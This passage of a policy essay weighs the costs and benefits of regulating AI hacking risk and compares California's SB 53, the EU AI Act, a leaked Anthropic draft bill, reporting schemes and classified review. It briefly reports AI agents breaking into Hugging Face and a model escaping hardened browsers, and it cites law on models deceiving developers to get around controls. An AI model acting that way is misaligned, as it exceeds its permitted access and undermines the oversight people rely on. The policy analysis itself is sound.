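| 20% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | The rule can't pay |

A rule for American companies can't do much about attackers who use models downloaded from China. If a third of the danger comes from people who would use a regulated model, the rule has to stop 60 percent of their attacks to cut the total danger by a fifth. If regulated models account for less than a fifth of the danger, no rule on those models alone can cut the total by that much.

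A rule's benefits can be added up across attacks of different sizes. If the yearly chance is 1.5 percent for a $100 billion attack and 10 percent for a $10 billion one, neither chance is high enough to justify the rule by itself. Together they represent $2.5 billion in expected losses a year, and cutting those losses by a fifth saves exactly $500 million.

The calculation leaves out deaths unless they are given a dollar value. At $13 million per life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, a $10 billion blackout that also killed 1,000 people would count as a $23 billion loss, and the break-even chance would fall from 25 to about 11 percent. The calculation also doesn't settle who should pay. AI companies might bear most of the cost while hospitals and utilities get most of the benefit, which helps explain why a rule can face fierce opposition even when its benefits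 to society exceed its costs. And if the rule keeps good security tools from defenders, it could even increase the risk.

### Are cyber fears an excuse for other controls?

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He accepted that the AI break-ins of 2026 were serious, but thought companies should be hardening their systems and policymakers should be discussing new solutions.

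The Internet Governance Project (IGP) at Georgia Tech worries more about governments. It notes that the United States classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. Encryption also protects people from hackers, so the comparison is apt. A government that restricts AI models with strong hacking skills could likewise weaken defenders, and it might have undisclosed reasons for doing so.

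IGP also criticizes Anthropic for saying in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. That call rested on the possibility of AI improving itself until people lose control, so it isn't a good example of cyber fears being used to justify a pause. Amodei's September essay is a better example, because it used the threat of a botnet to argue for slower progress in AI generally.

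The break-even calculation can test whether the cyber threat justifies a remedy as broad as slowing AI. Suppose a slowdown would cost $50 billion a year in lost benefits and would halve the chance of a $100 billion attack. It would break even only if such an attack were otherwise certain every year. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need more than evidence about hacking; they need other reasons, such as much larger disasters or a loss of human control. They may have good ones, and a single policy can address several dangers, but they should say which other risks they are relying on.

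Governments need much less evidence to justify narrower measures. Matt Hartman, a former official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Johnson that companies can monitor their agents, limit the agents' permissions and detect odd behavior. If rules requiring these steps cost $50 million a year and cut the chance of a $100 billion attack by only 2 percent, they would break even if the yearly chance of such an attack were 2.5 percent, the same as for the $500 million rule.

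### How much proof do laws require?

California's SB 53 imposes duties on large AI developers without first requiring proof that a model is dangerous. A large developer must publish the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risk, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework, but the law gives the state no power to block a model.

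The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand further safeguards if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard requires some evidence of danger, but not proof that an attack is close.

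Anthropic proposed a much higher standard for the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds, and the Commerce Department would have to make that case to a federal court.

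In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

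The word "imminent" would limit the government's power most. OpenAI's tests could show a court that Astra breaks out of hardened browsers, but not that somebody is about to use it in a billion-dollar attack. A 3 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack amounts to $3 billion in expected losses a year, yet a judge might reasonably say that an attack with a 3 percent chance of happening isn't imminent. Under this standard, a government could lose in court even when blocking the model would save far more than it cost.

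Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model over concerns about its hacking ability. LawAI, a legal research institute, says this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A government with that power could use it on weak evidence or against a company it dislikes. Blocking a model is also a substantive rule in Casper and colleagues' sense, so it should require more proof than a reporting duty does.

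That defense doesn't cover the rest of the draft. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Such standards would be process rules, which need much less proof. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could reduce the evidence available to a court while demanding more of it. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was "not precise enough". Its own June proposal was tougher, and would have required independent tests and let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026).

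Companies also set their own safety frameworks, which Bengio and colleagues found differ in which risks they cover and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all included thresholds for hacking ability. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic was still investigating cyber operations and had no formal threshold for them. It nevertheless withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. A company can be cautious without a written threshold, but outsiders then cannot check whether it has kept its word. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose where to set them.

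### Rules that produce evidence

A rule can be worth its cost even if it doesn't prevent any attacks itself. Suppose a strict rule would cost $2 billion a year and cut the chance of a $100 billion attack by 40 percent. Officials think the yearly chance of such an attack is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 8 percent. The rule would save an expected $200 million a year in the first case and $3.2 billion in the second. The average, $1.7 billion, is less than the rule's cost, so they should reject it.

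If they knew which figure was right, they could adopt the rule only when the risk was high. That would gain $1.2 billion a year in half of the cases, or $600 million a year on average. A reporting program with a 50 percent chance of giving them the answer would be worth $300 million a year. For comparison, IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that a House discussion draft would give the government's AI testing center $100 million a year to set standards and oversee private audits. Each year of delay in getting the answer would lose that year's gain.

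Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses can serve as precursors. Suppose utilities normally report ten serious near misses a year, and one year they report 20. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, they would report 20 or more only about 0.3 percent of the time, so officials could notice a real increase within a year. But the count could also double because more utilities report their near misses, so inspectors should examine a fixed sample of utilities every year.

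California's reporting rule would leave out many near misses. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face, so that break-in could qualify only under the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A better rule would also cover break-ins that caused no serious harm. It would require reports to state how far the attacker got, what stopped the attack, how many other organizations have the same weakness and how investigators know that AI was involved.

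CSIS notes that many organizations gain nothing by sharing what they know about an attack and that some can't because the data are proprietary. Confidential reporting, as used in aviation, is a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. A similar system could help a small water utility admit that it never changed a default password. It couldn't replace compulsory reporting, though, because a company could leave out its worst incidents.

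Outside evaluators can check what companies report, but only if they are independent. Under Anthropic's draft, an AI company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even if payment doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. When officials in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. A government could assign AI evaluators in the same way. It could also require companies to give evaluators enough time and computing power, and publish the terms of access along with the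 results.

Evaluators and utilities can supply evidence about the early steps of an attack, but a break-even calculation also requires a damage figure. If one analyst puts the cost of an attack at $5 billion and another at $10 billion, they will differ by a factor of two on how likely such an attack must be for a rule to pay for itself. An official body could publish a damage estimate for each large attack in a common format. Each estimate would separate repair costs from lost sales, subtract rivals' gains, give a range, and list deaths and injuries separately. Such an estimate might have prevented much of the dispute over NotPetya's cost.

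Exercises can improve estimates of how long a disruption would last. CISA runs a national exercise called Cyber Storm every two years. Like Cyber ShockWave, it can't test its designers' assumptions, such as how soon the power returns. A utility could learn more by disconnecting a copy of its control system and rebuilding it from backups. Staff would first write down how long they expected the rebuild to take. If 20 utilities each predicted one day and the median rebuild took five, officials would have good reason to raise their estimates of the damage from a real attack.

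Many AI researchers support, in principle, rules that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among researchers around the world, recommends that policymakers establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

### When the evidence is secret

Some of the best evidence about cyber risk would help attackers if it became public. An executive order in June 2026 told US agencies to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models need special attention. The public may therefore learn that a model met the threshold without learning what the threshold is. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

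"Trust us" is a poor answer to people who ask for proof, whether officials want to alarm or reassure them. If the government says a model is too dangerous to release, outsiders can't tell whether the decision is sound or an excuse for control. They also can't check a company's or government's claim that there is nothing to worry about, such as the British government's reassurance about the power plant that hackers shut down in 2026. Secrecy also hurts honest officials, who may have strong evidence of danger but no way to convince skeptics.

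Reviewers with security clearances can examine evidence that the public can't. They could watch a model attack a protected system, inspect unpatched flaws, and read intelligence about foreign governments' intentions. They could also see how US agencies recognized AI-written code in the attacks on Siemens controllers. The public version of their report could still reveal how many attacks the model attempted and how many succeeded, whether the target had its normal defenses on, and whether models already available could do the same. It should include the reviewers' estimate of the risk and any dissent.

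The 1990s dispute over encryption is a useful precedent. The National Research Council set up a 16-member committee to study US encryption policy, and 13 of the members had security clearances. After classified briefings, the committee concluded that the country could debate the policy reasonably without the classified material. This conclusion was credible because the cleared members had seen that material and could have decided otherwise.

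A review is informative only if the reviewers sometimes reject warnings. If a panel endorsed 90 percent of sound warnings and 20 percent of unsound ones, its endorsement would multiply the odds that a warning is sound by 4.5. An endorsement from a panel that approved nearly every warning would barely change those odds. Governments should therefore publish how often a panel rejects the warnings it reviews, and appoint some members who doubt the danger and some who take it very seriously.

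Companies can keep some evidence secret now and let everyone check it later. A company that finds an unpatched flaw can publish a cryptographic hash of its report, a short code calculated from the text that doesn't reveal the contents. After the software maker has fixed the flaw and users have had time to install the patch, the company can release the report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that the report existed when the hash was published, but an outside tester still has to confirm that the exploit works.

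Congress can also demand evidence that companies would rather keep private. Before the November 2026 elections, IAPP reported that House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power in case they won the chamber, which they did. Such a committee could ask OpenAI for the records of the Hugging Face break-in that the outside investigators agreed not to assess, including those showing how badly the agents had compromised the company's systems.
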